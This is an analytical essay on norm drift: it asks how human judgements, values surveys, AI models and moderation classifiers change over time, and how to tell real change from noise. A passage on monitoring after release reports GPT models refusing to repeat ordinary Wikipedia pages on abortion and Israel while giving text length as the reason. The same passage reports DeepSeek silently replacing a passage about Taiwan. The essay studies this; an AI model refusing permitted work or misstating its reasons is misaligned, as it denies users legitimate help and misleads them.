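Archives rarely show the same person judging the same post twice, so a change in the votes may only mean that different people voted. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same people the same question more than once. They can also test a model repeatedly, or compare its answers with surveys from different years.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

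In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, over up to two weeks. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

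Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the characteristics and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise. They then calculated each person's response stability, the share of times the person gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who chose the same patient nine times out of ten would have a stability of 0.9. On average, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

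The upper figure is larger than it seems. A person who flipped a coin every time would still give one answer more often than the other by chance, and over three sessions, or six presentations, would depart from that answer only 34% of the time on average.

People were most consistent on the two comparisons where nearly all the characteristics favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more often when the advantages were evenly balanced and when the researchers estimated that they found the comparison more difficult. Moderators' decisions may likewise vary most on borderline posts, even when the norm is stable.

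A second measure, model stability, measures how consistently a person weighs the patients' characteristics between sessions. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model, a simple formula that predicts choices from the differences between the patients. They applied each person's formulas from two sessions to the same 10,000 random comparisons, measured how often the predictions agreed, and corrected for chance. If the formulas agreed on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

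Each formula is based on only 60 answers, so formulas from different sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's priorities never changed. That disagreement should not grow with the time between sessions, but stability fell slightly as the gap lengthened (a rank correlation of −0.12). This is modest evidence that some people's way of deciding changed.

### Telling change from noise

A changed answer can reflect a changed view, fatigue or chance. Repeating a question within a session helps separate these. People are unlikely to change their moral views in 20 minutes, so disagreement between the two answers gives an estimate of the noise.

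Suppose a person chooses patient A with probability *p₁* in the first session and *p₂* in a later one, and that each answer is independent of the others. Two answers from the first session differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two from the later session with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). Let D_within be the average of these two figures, and D_between the probability that an answer from one session differs from an answer from the other. Then:

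D_between − D_within = (p₁ − p₂)²

If the person's tendency hasn't changed, answers differ as often within sessions as between them, however erratic they are. If the probability of a particular answer is 0.9 in the first session (*p₁*) and 0.6 in the second (*p₂*), answers differ 33% of the time within sessions and 42% of the time between them, an excess of nine percentage points. A researcher who ignored the repeats within sessions might take the whole 42% as evidence of changed views.

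Small changes are hard to detect this way because the difference is squared. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only one percentage point to the disagreement between sessions, so a researcher would need very many repeated answers to notice it. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

Even a clear excess does not prove that someone's views have changed, since they may have been more tired on one of the days. Keswani and colleagues' measure of response stability combines repeats within and between sessions, so it cannot separate noise from change in the 6% to 20%.

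Some of the more systematic changes are also ambiguous. Many participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. They might have been working out what mattered to them, or just saving effort. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

### Prediction errors for unstable participants

To see how instability affects AI models, the researchers divided the participants at the median of each stability measure. This left 147 people who were stable on both measures and 153 who were unstable on both. For each person, they trained a small neural network on pairs of patients, using an adaptation of DPO. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for the unstable group. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's pooled answers made more errors overall, and the gap between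 the groups was five points.

Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. More training data or newer data would not reduce this error.

The errors over time are more informative. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. Constant noise would keep the error rate high without making it rise. Either these people's priorities were moving away from those the model had learned, or their answers were becoming more careless. A developer would have to decide whether the model should follow the earlier or the later view only if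 the priorities had changed.

### From two weeks to several years

These results can't be converted into a yearly rate of norm drift. Someone who gives an unusual answer 15% of the time this week will probably do the same in five years, because noise doesn't accumulate. A real trend accumulates but may be too small to detect at first. If support for a norm fell by one percentage point a month, it would fall by 60 points in five years but by only half a point in two weeks, which is well within the margin of error of about five points for a sample of 404 people.

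Individual members' judgements can also change without affecting the community's overall judgement. If 100 members switch from accepting link-only answers to rejecting them and another 100 switch the other way, the community's approval rate stays the same.

The participants were also laypeople answering hypothetical questions alone, with no shared forum, moderators or influx of newcomers. A comparable study of an online community would have to show members the same posts every few months for years, repeating some within each session, and recruit new members along the way.

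### Models compared with successive values surveys

Surveys that run for decades provide the longer record, although they track countries rather than online communities. The World Values Survey has covered religion, politics, family and other subjects since 1981. Its waves are several years apart, and each usually has a new sample of people.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared language models with waves 5, 6 and 7, which began in about 2005. They used the 75 suitable questions that all three waves had in common. For each question, the model had to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. Liu and colleagues then compared its estimates with a country's real results:

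alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − WD / (N − 1) ]

*N* is the number of possible answers. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the model puts 20% of people one step from their real answer. WD is then 0.2, and the alignment on that question is 1 − 0.2/3, or 0.93. If the same 20% were three steps away, the alignment would be 0.8.

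GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched wave 7 best. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the people who rate answers during a model's training are living now, and because the internet has more recent text than old text. Both reasons are plausible, but the study did not test them.

The choice of countries favoured this result. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only countries where the model did about as well on wave 7 as the average of all countries' answers would have. This left six countries for GPT-5, including Argentina, Japan and South Korea, and seven for DeepSeek-R1, including Germany and the United States. Since models usually did worse than that average, the rule tended to select countries where they were unusually close to wave 7. In those countries, the models would probably match earlier waves somewhat less well even if they did not generally match recent opinion better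 than older opinion.

The average score can also hide outdated answers on particular subjects. Suppose a model matched a country perfectly on all 75 questions, and then opinion on one yes-or-no question shifted from 90% in favour to 10%. The model would be badly wrong about that question, but its average score would fall by only 0.011.

### How far behind the models are

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, ran a stronger test on newer models. They chose 40 countries that took part in at least three survey waves between about 1999 and 2023, regardless of how well the models matched them. They used ten survey indicators to place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on self-expression. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

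The researchers placed each model's answers about a country on the same map. For the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved, they also found the survey wave closest to the answers the model gave when the prompt did not mention a year. The table's last column covers the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction. It gives the median share of the real movement that each model reproduced when the prompts named the years.

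| Model | Average distance from latest survey | Countries where latest wave was closest | Average lag | Share of movement reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 57% | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 57% | 4.7 years | 68% |

Averaged over the 36 countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest survey wave, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' result. For individual countries, however, the closest wave was often an earlier one. The models' answers seem to reflect fairly recent views in most countries but outdated views in some.

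I suspect the lags in the table are partly an effect of the method. It can't match a model to anything later than the latest survey, so errors can only make a model look behind. If a country had three waves and a model's answers matched one at random, the latest would be closest a third of the time, and the average lag would be one wave. Claude's results, 36% and 0.97 waves, are close to this. The models' typical errors were also larger than the change in the slowest-changing countries over a decade, so they could easily make the wrong wave the closest.

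However, the true lag could be longer than the table suggests, because the researchers counted it from each country's latest survey, which for many countries was in about 2018. A model that matched a survey six years older than that would reflect the country as it was in 2012. Without a newer survey, nobody can say how far the country has moved since 2018.

When the prompts named the years, the models usually moved a country in the right direction but not far enough, so the understated changes do not depend on finding the closest wave. The models did worse when a country had changed course. Six countries, including India and Japan, had moved one way on the map and then back. The models reproduced both the turn and at least half of the distance in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

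Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt did little to bring a model up to date, changing the average distance from the true position by less than 0.01. This is a limited test, because a prompt with no year already suggests the present. Even so, developers probably can't rely on putting today's date in the prompt to make a model follow a community's current norms.

A professional group is a closer parallel to an online community. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with several years of surveys of cybersecurity practitioners. The match was weak in every year, and none of the models followed the changes in the practitioners' answers. A model stuck in 2019, for example, should match the 2019 survey well, so these results do not mean that the models were stuck in an earlier year.

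The same distinction between bias and lag matters over shorter periods. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used predictions collected almost daily from nine model set-ups during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine overestimated the share of voters with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, and internet access did not reliably help. An overestimate that persists all season is a bias rather than a lag. The prompts also asked for a forecast of post-election exit polls, so a model's answer could have differed from the current polls because it predicted a change in opinion.

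### Models that change after release

People can change while a model stays fixed, but a company can also change a model that people are already using. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* by giving models the same requests about every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and asked each model to repeat the text. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

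Refusal rates on some topics changed sharply without any announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30%. These percentages are based on very few pages, and GPT-5's entire rise came from two newly refused pages.

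Models also give different answers to the same request by chance, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. The model refused all 100 requests to repeat "History of abortion", and it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. With a refusal rate of 75%, two single tests would give different results 37.5% of the time even if the model stayed the same.

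These repeated requests show that GPT-4.1 was consistently refusing several abortion pages by September. They don't show how often it refused earlier, because the researchers had made only single requests before the rise. The researchers still conclude that refusals probably increased, which seems reasonable because the model had previously repeated pages that it later refused nearly every time. They describe no repeated requests for the pages about Israel, so the evidence of a change there is weaker.

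Refusals are also an imperfect measure of a model's norms. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. A drop in explicit refusals can look like an improvement even when the model is no more willing to help. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan. By April, it was replacing the passage with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China".

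Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a cheaper and more sensitive test. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies provide models to developers. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared each shift with the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them.

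This method can't distinguish a new version of a model from new hardware or software, and it doesn't show which norms a change affected. It is still relevant to the GPT-4.1 result, because Chauvin and colleagues were recording that model in August 2025 and detected no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A major update to the model at that time therefore seems less likely, although their test could have missed a small update or a separate filter for certain topics.

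Behaviour also changes when a company replaces one version of a model with another. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused requests much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

A gap between a model and a community can therefore develop when either one changes. Suppose a women's health forum uses a company's model to answer common questions, and its members have always welcomed factual answers about abortion medication. If an update makes the model refuse these questions, it no longer follows the forum's norms, even though the members haven't changed their minds. This is not stale alignment, and training the model on more recent posts might not fix it, especially if a separate filter causes the refusals.

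To find out whether the members or the model had changed, the forum's moderators would need answers from both at two dates, with enough repeats at each date to measure random variation. The main obstacle to testing the model is cost. Dai and colleagues estimate that testing DeepSeek and the two GPT models once a week would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating every request to measure random variation could make the testing a hundred times as expensive.

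## Older classifiers tested on newer speech

In a time-split test, researchers train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as abusive and acceptable, on posts from one period and test it on posts from another. This requires only an archive of dated and labelled posts, whereas repeated surveys take years. Most of the tests relevant to community norms concern hate speech and other abuse, where an outdated classifier may miss harmful posts or flag harmless ones.

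### The grid of periods

In the full version of the test, researchers divide an archive into periods with equal numbers of posts, train one classifier on each period and test it on every other. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, ran the half of these tests in which the test posts are newer than the training posts. In one task, the model had to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. The table gives the results for a model that used GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. The scores are F1, out of 100, which is high only if a model finds most of the names and raises few false alarms.

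| Test year | Trained on 2014 | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2016 | Trained on 2017 | Trained on 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55.2 | | | | |
| 2016 | 56.2 | 57.1 | | | |
| 2017 | 55.1 | 54.0 | 59.4 | | |
| 2018 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 57.8 | |
| 2019 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 63.0 |

Each column follows one model as the tweets get newer. The 2014 model scored 55.2 on tweets from 2015 and 54.1 on tweets from 2019, a loss of about one point. The bottom row compares all five models on the 2019 tweets, where the 2014 model scored nearly nine points below the 2018 model. That gap measures how much newer training data helps, not how much the 2014 model deteriorated.

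A classifier can score higher on newer text and still benefit from newer training data. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained to recognise negative product reviews using examples from 2001–2003. Its score rose from 69.9 on reviews from the next three years to 73.9 on reviews from 2016–2018, but training on reviews from 2013–2015 instead gave 78.9. A RoBERTa model trained on newspaper articles from 1987–1989 to sort them by section did get worse, falling from 84.2 to 78.2 by 2002–2004.

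In their r/Jokes experiment, Spangher and colleagues compared two models on the same later jokes. This comparison can't show whether the older model had become worse at predicting what members liked, because that would require testing the older model on jokes from different periods.

Columns can also mislead, because some test years are easier than others. In the tweet task, every RoBERTa model scored about ten points higher on 2019 than on 2018, regardless of its training year. A researcher therefore needs the columns to see whether a model's score fell, and the rows to see whether a newer model would have avoided the fall.

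Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately chose tasks in which the correct answer does not depend on the date. For example, "Paris" was the name of a place in both 2014 and 2019. Any decline in performance on these tasks therefore comes from changes in language and subject matter. In abuse detection, the correct answer can also change over time.

Developers also train most current classifiers in two stages, first on general text (pre-training) and then on labelled examples, and either set of text can be out of date. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pre-trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each on labelled examples from news, Twitter and science. A one-year gap between the labelled examples and the test lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 0.4 points for a one-year gap between the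 pre-training text and the test. Up-to-date labelled examples did not remove the drop caused by older pre-training text. The newest model also did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama era, so a newer model is not necessarily better at classifying old posts.

### Comments on a German newspaper's website

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) tested classifiers on comments both older and newer than their training data. Readers had submitted the comments to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%. The dataset includes the rejected comments, which most archives don't keep.

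The researchers balanced the numbers of accepted and rejected comments, made five consecutive four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each, and trained a classifier on each block. The classifiers relied on how often 3,000 common words and word pairs appeared. This method is much older than today's language models, so the size of the losses is mainly of historical interest.

F1 generally fell as the time between the training and test comments grew, by up to 31 points when the test comments were newer. It fell little or not at all when they were older. The researchers also ranked the words in each block by a measure of importance, and found that the rankings were less similar for blocks further apart in time. The block from March to June 2020 had unusually low similarity and low scores. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in comments from March and April 2020, up from 123 in the previous two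 months.

The labels were the moderators' decisions at the time, so they could have changed along with the newspaper's norms. Justen and colleagues mention new hate-speech regulations and a manager's decision to change the threshold as possible causes, but think changes in language are more likely.

The older classifier misclassified newer comments more than the newer classifier misclassified older ones, which supports new vocabulary as the explanation. If moderators had reversed their judgement of some common kind of comment, each classifier should have misclassified comments from the other period. New vocabulary mainly affects the older classifier, because training data from 2019 doesn't include "lockdown", while data from 2020 includes most of the words people used in 2019. The moderators' standards may still have changed to a smaller degree.

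In a second test, the researchers trained one classifier on the first year of comments and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, about a third of them from the last eight months. Between November 2019 and June 2020, the first classifier's F1 fell from 65.5 to 47.3 and the second's from 69.3 to 57.2. The first lost 18 points and the second lost 12, so the gap between them grew by only six. The second classifier declined even though it was trained on some comments from the same months, perhaps because the later comments were harder to judge.

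*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a classifier to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, so the community's behaviour supplied the labels. The accuracy of a classifier trained only once gradually declined over 52 weeks, while that of a version retrained every quarter remained much more stable. The decline might reflect a change in which questions members welcomed, but the questions themselves also changed. The retrained version had more data as well as newer data, which may explain part of its advantage.

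### Other languages and newer models

Elapsed time is a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random splits with chronological ones in five collections of posts. On English tweets spanning 33 months, RoBERTa scored 17 points lower with the chronological split than with the random one. On Chinese comments spanning eight years, a similar model lost less than one point. The researchers suggest this may be because the Chinese collection covers only sexism, so its topics changed less.

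Harder test posts do not seem to explain the English result. A language model not trained on these tweets scored seven points higher on the latest ones than on a random sample. Both splits used the same labels, which annotators had assigned as part of building the dataset. The loss is therefore better evidence that sexist and racist tweets had changed than that people had changed their minds about them.

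*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested newer models on 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year between 2013 and 2022. Three native speakers labelled all of them under the same guidelines. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 scored 88.4 on the 2022 tweets but only 57.9 on those from 2013. The 2013 tweets may be harder to classify regardless of when a model's training data was written, since a model trained on tweets from all ten years scored only 64.0 on them, and GPT-5, without any training on the tweets, scored 59.9.

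The mismatch in dates therefore explains at most about six of the 30 points. The early tweets had a more varied vocabulary and fewer hateful examples, which probably made them harder for every model. The yearly scores are also noisy, because each year has only about 200 test tweets. GPT-5, for example, scored 82.3 on tweets from 2020, 69.7 on those from 2021 and 90.6 on those from 2022.

Some classifiers get only slightly worse on newer speech. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on earlier material from Civil Comments, a public collection of news comments, and tested it on comments from 2017. They set its threshold to catch 85% of toxic comments, and it caught 84.5%. After they updated it with 800 selected recent comments, it caught 87.8%. As in the product-review task, newer data helped even though the old model had hardly deteriorated.

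### Hatevolution

Developers often compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that may be years old. In *Hatevolution* (June 2025), Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues examined whether high scores on such benchmarks predict how well a model handles changing hate speech. They ran two experiments on 20 language models and moderation tools, without training them further.

The first experiment used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated 2017 to 2022. The models labelled each post as hateful or not, and the researchers calculated F1 for each label and year. The second used 341 pairs of sentences from Reddit. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one contained a word or usage that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Nothing else differed, so if a model labelled the two sentences differently, the new word or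 usage was the cause. The table shows the results for six models.

| Model | Hateful posts, 2017 | Hateful posts, 2022 | Other posts, 2017 | Other posts, 2022 | Label changed by new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 60.3 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 9.4% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 74.8 | 55.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.5 | 52.5 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 14.9% |
| Perspective API | 49.4 | 44.3 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 2.9% |
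| mT0-large | 50.5 | 38.1 | 54.6 | 62.9 | 14.1% |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0 | 0 | 67.1 | 82.8 | 0% |

Most models' scores on hateful posts fell over the six years, while their scores on other posts rose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on older associations. For example, a model may treat "gammon" as a kind of ham and miss its newer use as a political insult.

Much of this pattern could simply reflect a smaller share of hateful posts in the newer data. FLAN-T5-small never correctly identified a hateful post, so it probably labelled nearly everything as harmless. If a share *p* of the posts is harmless, a model that labels them all harmless has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) on harmless posts. By this formula, FLAN-T5-small's scores imply that about 50% of the posts from 2017 were hateful, but only about 29% of those from 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, the same rate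 of false alarms produces more false alarms for each hateful post found, so F1 on hateful posts falls.

Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it found about 81% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022. It wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. Its performance declined, but much less than the fall in its score from 76.2 to 60.3 suggests.

The researchers did not try to separate new topics and meanings from changes in what people find offensive, but the second experiment largely does so because the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs, so unfamiliar words alone can change the label a model gives. A low rate is not always a good sign. FLAN-T5-small had a rate of zero because it gave every sentence the same label.

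Rankings on four static benchmarks did not predict rankings in either experiment. Rank correlations were between −0.28 and −0.15 in the first and between −0.31 and 0.19 in the second, while the benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few models, and all eight 90% intervals include zero.

The first experiment ranked models by their average score over the six years, not by how much their scores declined. The weak correlation could therefore come from differences between Singaporean Reddit posts and the posts in the benchmarks, even if hate speech had not changed.

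*New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) tested models on Chinese posts and found that all of them did worse on posts with newly coined terms. More recently released models generally did better, and a small model with web search outperformed larger models without it, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Web search can supply the meaning of an unfamiliar word, but a model with the right definition may still be wrong about whether a particular forum accepts the word.

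### Words that became insults

The longest record of such words is *HALTT*, a lexicon that Franzese, Benamara and colleagues published in November 2026. They started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words and looked for words with both a neutral and a derogatory meaning that appeared in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. After filtering by language models and manual checks, 19 words remained, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen".

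These words kept their neutral meanings. People still use "snowflake" for ice crystals, and the word could also become an insult without anyone changing their mind about that use. Most of the lexicon's examples are therefore language drift. A fixed list of hateful words, like the one in the Gab study, would miss such insults until someone added them, and might then count innocent uses as hateful.

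Former medical terms are a harder case. If doctors once used a word neutrally for a diagnosis and people now object to that use, people's judgement of it has changed. The lexicon includes such words, but it records their meanings and frequency, not readers' reactions to them.

All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspapers rarely printed insults and many of the modern posts came from extremist forums. The lexicon therefore can't show whether words become offensive more often than they stop being offensive, as when the people targeted by a slur reclaim it. The 37-year gap between the two collections also makes it impossible to tell when in that period a word changed.

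The researchers found that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they always had been. To reduce this bias, they first hid each word and showed the model only its definitions. They later asked two Gemini 3 models to judge the words as an early twentieth-century linguist and as a modern one. Repeated runs of the same model produced lists of changed words that overlapped by only about 20% on average. A model's guess at how a community judged posts in the past is therefore a poor substitute for records from the time.

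### Relabelling old posts

None of these studies had a community's current members relabel its old posts under the same conditions as before. That control would separate changes in what people post from changes in how members judge it. Experiments that alter the labels on fixed posts can show how a model responds to a new norm, but they can't show whether a real community has adopted one.

Suppose a classifier trained on a forum's posts from 2016 agrees with 90% of moderators' decisions on other posts from that year, but with only 70% of their decisions on this year's posts. When today's moderators relabel the 2016 test posts, the classifier agrees with 84% of the new labels. Six points of the 20-point drop are therefore associated with different judgements of the same posts. The other 14 appear only when the posts change too, but they may still include some norm drift if moderators have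 changed their minds about a kind of post that was rare in 2016.

The forum could test for stale alignment directly by having today's moderators relabel the training posts as well, then training a second classifier on the new labels. Both classifiers would have learned from the same text, so if the second did better on this year's posts, the old labels would be the cause.

Several studies have relabelled old posts, but a changed label in any of them could reflect the annotators or the instructions rather than the passage of time. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) compared labels given to Civil Comments in 2017, 2022 and 2023. Different people did the labelling each time, and in 2023 experts labelled 50 comments. For *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five researchers relabelled 100 samples from each of three datasets, and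 the labels depended on how strictly they interpreted the text. *Explain the Flag* (2026) used a new definition of hate speech, which the original labels did not always fit.

A proper control would use the original instructions and people with a similar role in the community. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that judgements of abuse shift between labelling sessions, so today's moderators would also have to label some posts twice to measure this noise, as in the kidney study.

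The researchers would also have to keep the original classifier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity-rating tool, vary considerably between evaluation periods.

Even this control is imperfect because words change meaning. A moderator who knows "gammon" only as an insult might misread an old comment about dinner. Showing moderators the date and surrounding conversation would help, and they could also explain what they think each disputed post means before judging it.

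Dataset makers can make relabelling easier by recording both when posts were written and when they were judged. An example in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a collection of tweets that includes both dates and the instructions for annotators, because its makers expected perceptions to change. The German newspaper's archive would also be a good starting point, since it has the date of every comment, the moderators' decisions and the text of rejected comments.

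## Tests that change the rule and keep the posts

Few communities relabel their old posts after a norm changes, but a platform can do so as an experiment. It revises a rule, asks moderators to label the same posts again, and tests a model against both sets of labels.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, ran a test like this at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They collected 50,000 public posts related to hostility between men and women, and twenty expert moderators rated each post as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. For example, a controversial opinion in a restrained tone is low risk, while hate speech or explicit abuse is high risk.

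Content-safety experts then wrote four exemptions that moved a post to a lower level. They covered:

- sadness or frustration without hostility, such as missing a former partner
- constructive views, such as advice on how couples can settle a disagreement
- legal or safety information that does not refer to real events or public controversies
- factual discussion of one person that does not generalise to all men or all women.

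The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. The experts wrote the exemptions to simulate a realistic policy revision, without input from Xiaohongshu's users, so the new labels reflect a company's rule rather than a change in what the community accepts. The test can show whether a system follows a new rule once someone has stated it. The exemptions only lowered risk levels, so the results may not apply to a rule that becomes stricter.

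### Voting by precedent

The researchers' own system, CaseLaw, compares each new post with earlier posts that moderators have already labelled, which serve as precedents. It works as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the evidence from the post, including any text in images and speech in videos. It keeps about six to eight suspicious passages in their original wording and adds a summary of the main claim, the topic and the type of expression.
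2. An encoder turns this extract into an embedding.
3. The program retrieves the 16 most similar precedents from a library of 40,000.
4. Each precedent has its own similarity threshold. If the new post is at least that similar, the precedent casts one vote for its own label.
5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no precedent reaches its threshold, a human moderator decides.

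The thresholds are higher for precedents whose hostility is only implied. A precedent with an open insult might need a similarity of 0.7 to the new post to count, and a sarcastic one 0.9. If the new post had a similarity of 0.8 to both, only the openly insulting precedent would count. This makes it less likely that a harmless post will be flagged because it resembles a sarcastic one.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected precedents and relabel them. NoteCap, the encoder and the embeddings stay the same. Suppose all 16 precedents for a new post are complaints about one ex-boyfriend, and all are labelled "medium". Once moderators relabel nine of them as safe, the system will classify similar posts as safe.

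Relabelling makes the old posts count towards the new label, which avoids the long lag in the earlier density calculation. But if moderators found and relabelled only seven of the 16, the old label would still win by nine votes to seven. Lu and colleagues suggest using keywords and example posts to find affected precedents, but they do not report how many this would miss. Their experiment did not need this search because the benchmark already had a revised label for every post.

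The method also relies on NoteCap keeping every detail that a future rule will depend on. For instance, the exemption for legal information does not apply if the post refers to a real event. If NoteCap had left out a passing mention of such an event, relabelling the precedents would not restore it.

### Which systems received the new rule

A classifier that followed the old policy perfectly would score 80% under the new one, even though its ability to recognise hostility had not changed. It would be right about all 40,000 posts whose labels stayed the same and wrong about all 10,000 whose labels changed.

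Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with five other systems on a test set of 5,000 posts. The table gives average precision and recall across the four risk levels. Of the posts a system assigns to a level, precision is the share that belong there. Recall is the share of the posts belonging at a level that the system assigns to it. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many of the relabelled posts each system got right, as explained below.

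| System | What the study says about the update | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after | Changed posts right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the policy | Version of the policy not stated | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | 31% |
| Prompt with examples | Examples kept their old labels | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 9% |
| Llama Guard | Used its own fixed categories | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 | 15% |
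| Fine-tuning | No mention of retraining | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 22% |
| Class-RAG | No mention of new examples | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 16% |
| CaseLaw | Precedents relabelled | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while fine-tuning and Class-RAG lost between 11 and 14. The comparison is only fair if the other systems also had the new rule, but CaseLaw is the only one the researchers say they updated. They deliberately kept the old labels in the prompt with examples. The fine-tuned model's training data included policy information, but they do not report retraining it on the revised labels.

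Under the new policy, fine-tuning and Class-RAG scored about as well as one would expect if they were still applying the old one. Suppose the fine-tuned model was still right about 76.6% of the posts whose labels had not changed. Those posts are four fifths of the total, so they would contribute 61.3 points to its new score of 65.6. The other 4.3 points would have to come from the relabelled fifth, so the model would have got about 22% of those posts right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four levels. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimate treats average recall as overall accuracy and assumes that a fifth of the test labels changed.

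Class-RAG's result is the more surprising of the two, because its designers meant it to be easy to update. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a system that finds the two safe examples and the two unsafe examples most similar to the input, then passes them to a fine-tuned language model, which makes the decision. They say that changes to the library of examples can take effect within minutes or hours, compared with days or weeks for retraining. In one of their tests, on prompts for image generators, adding examples from new sources raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791, where 1 is perfect. That test involved unfamiliar content rather than a new rule, but it shows that the contents of the library can greatly affect the system's performance.

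The Xiaohongshu results are therefore good evidence that relabelling precedents works and that a system left on the old policy does badly. They do not show whether CaseLaw adapts better than a retrained model or an updated Class-RAG. The researchers could have tested both, because the revised labels for the 40,000 training posts already existed. Under the original policy, where the comparison was fairer, CaseLaw scored about five points higher than Class-RAG.

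### The work of relabelling

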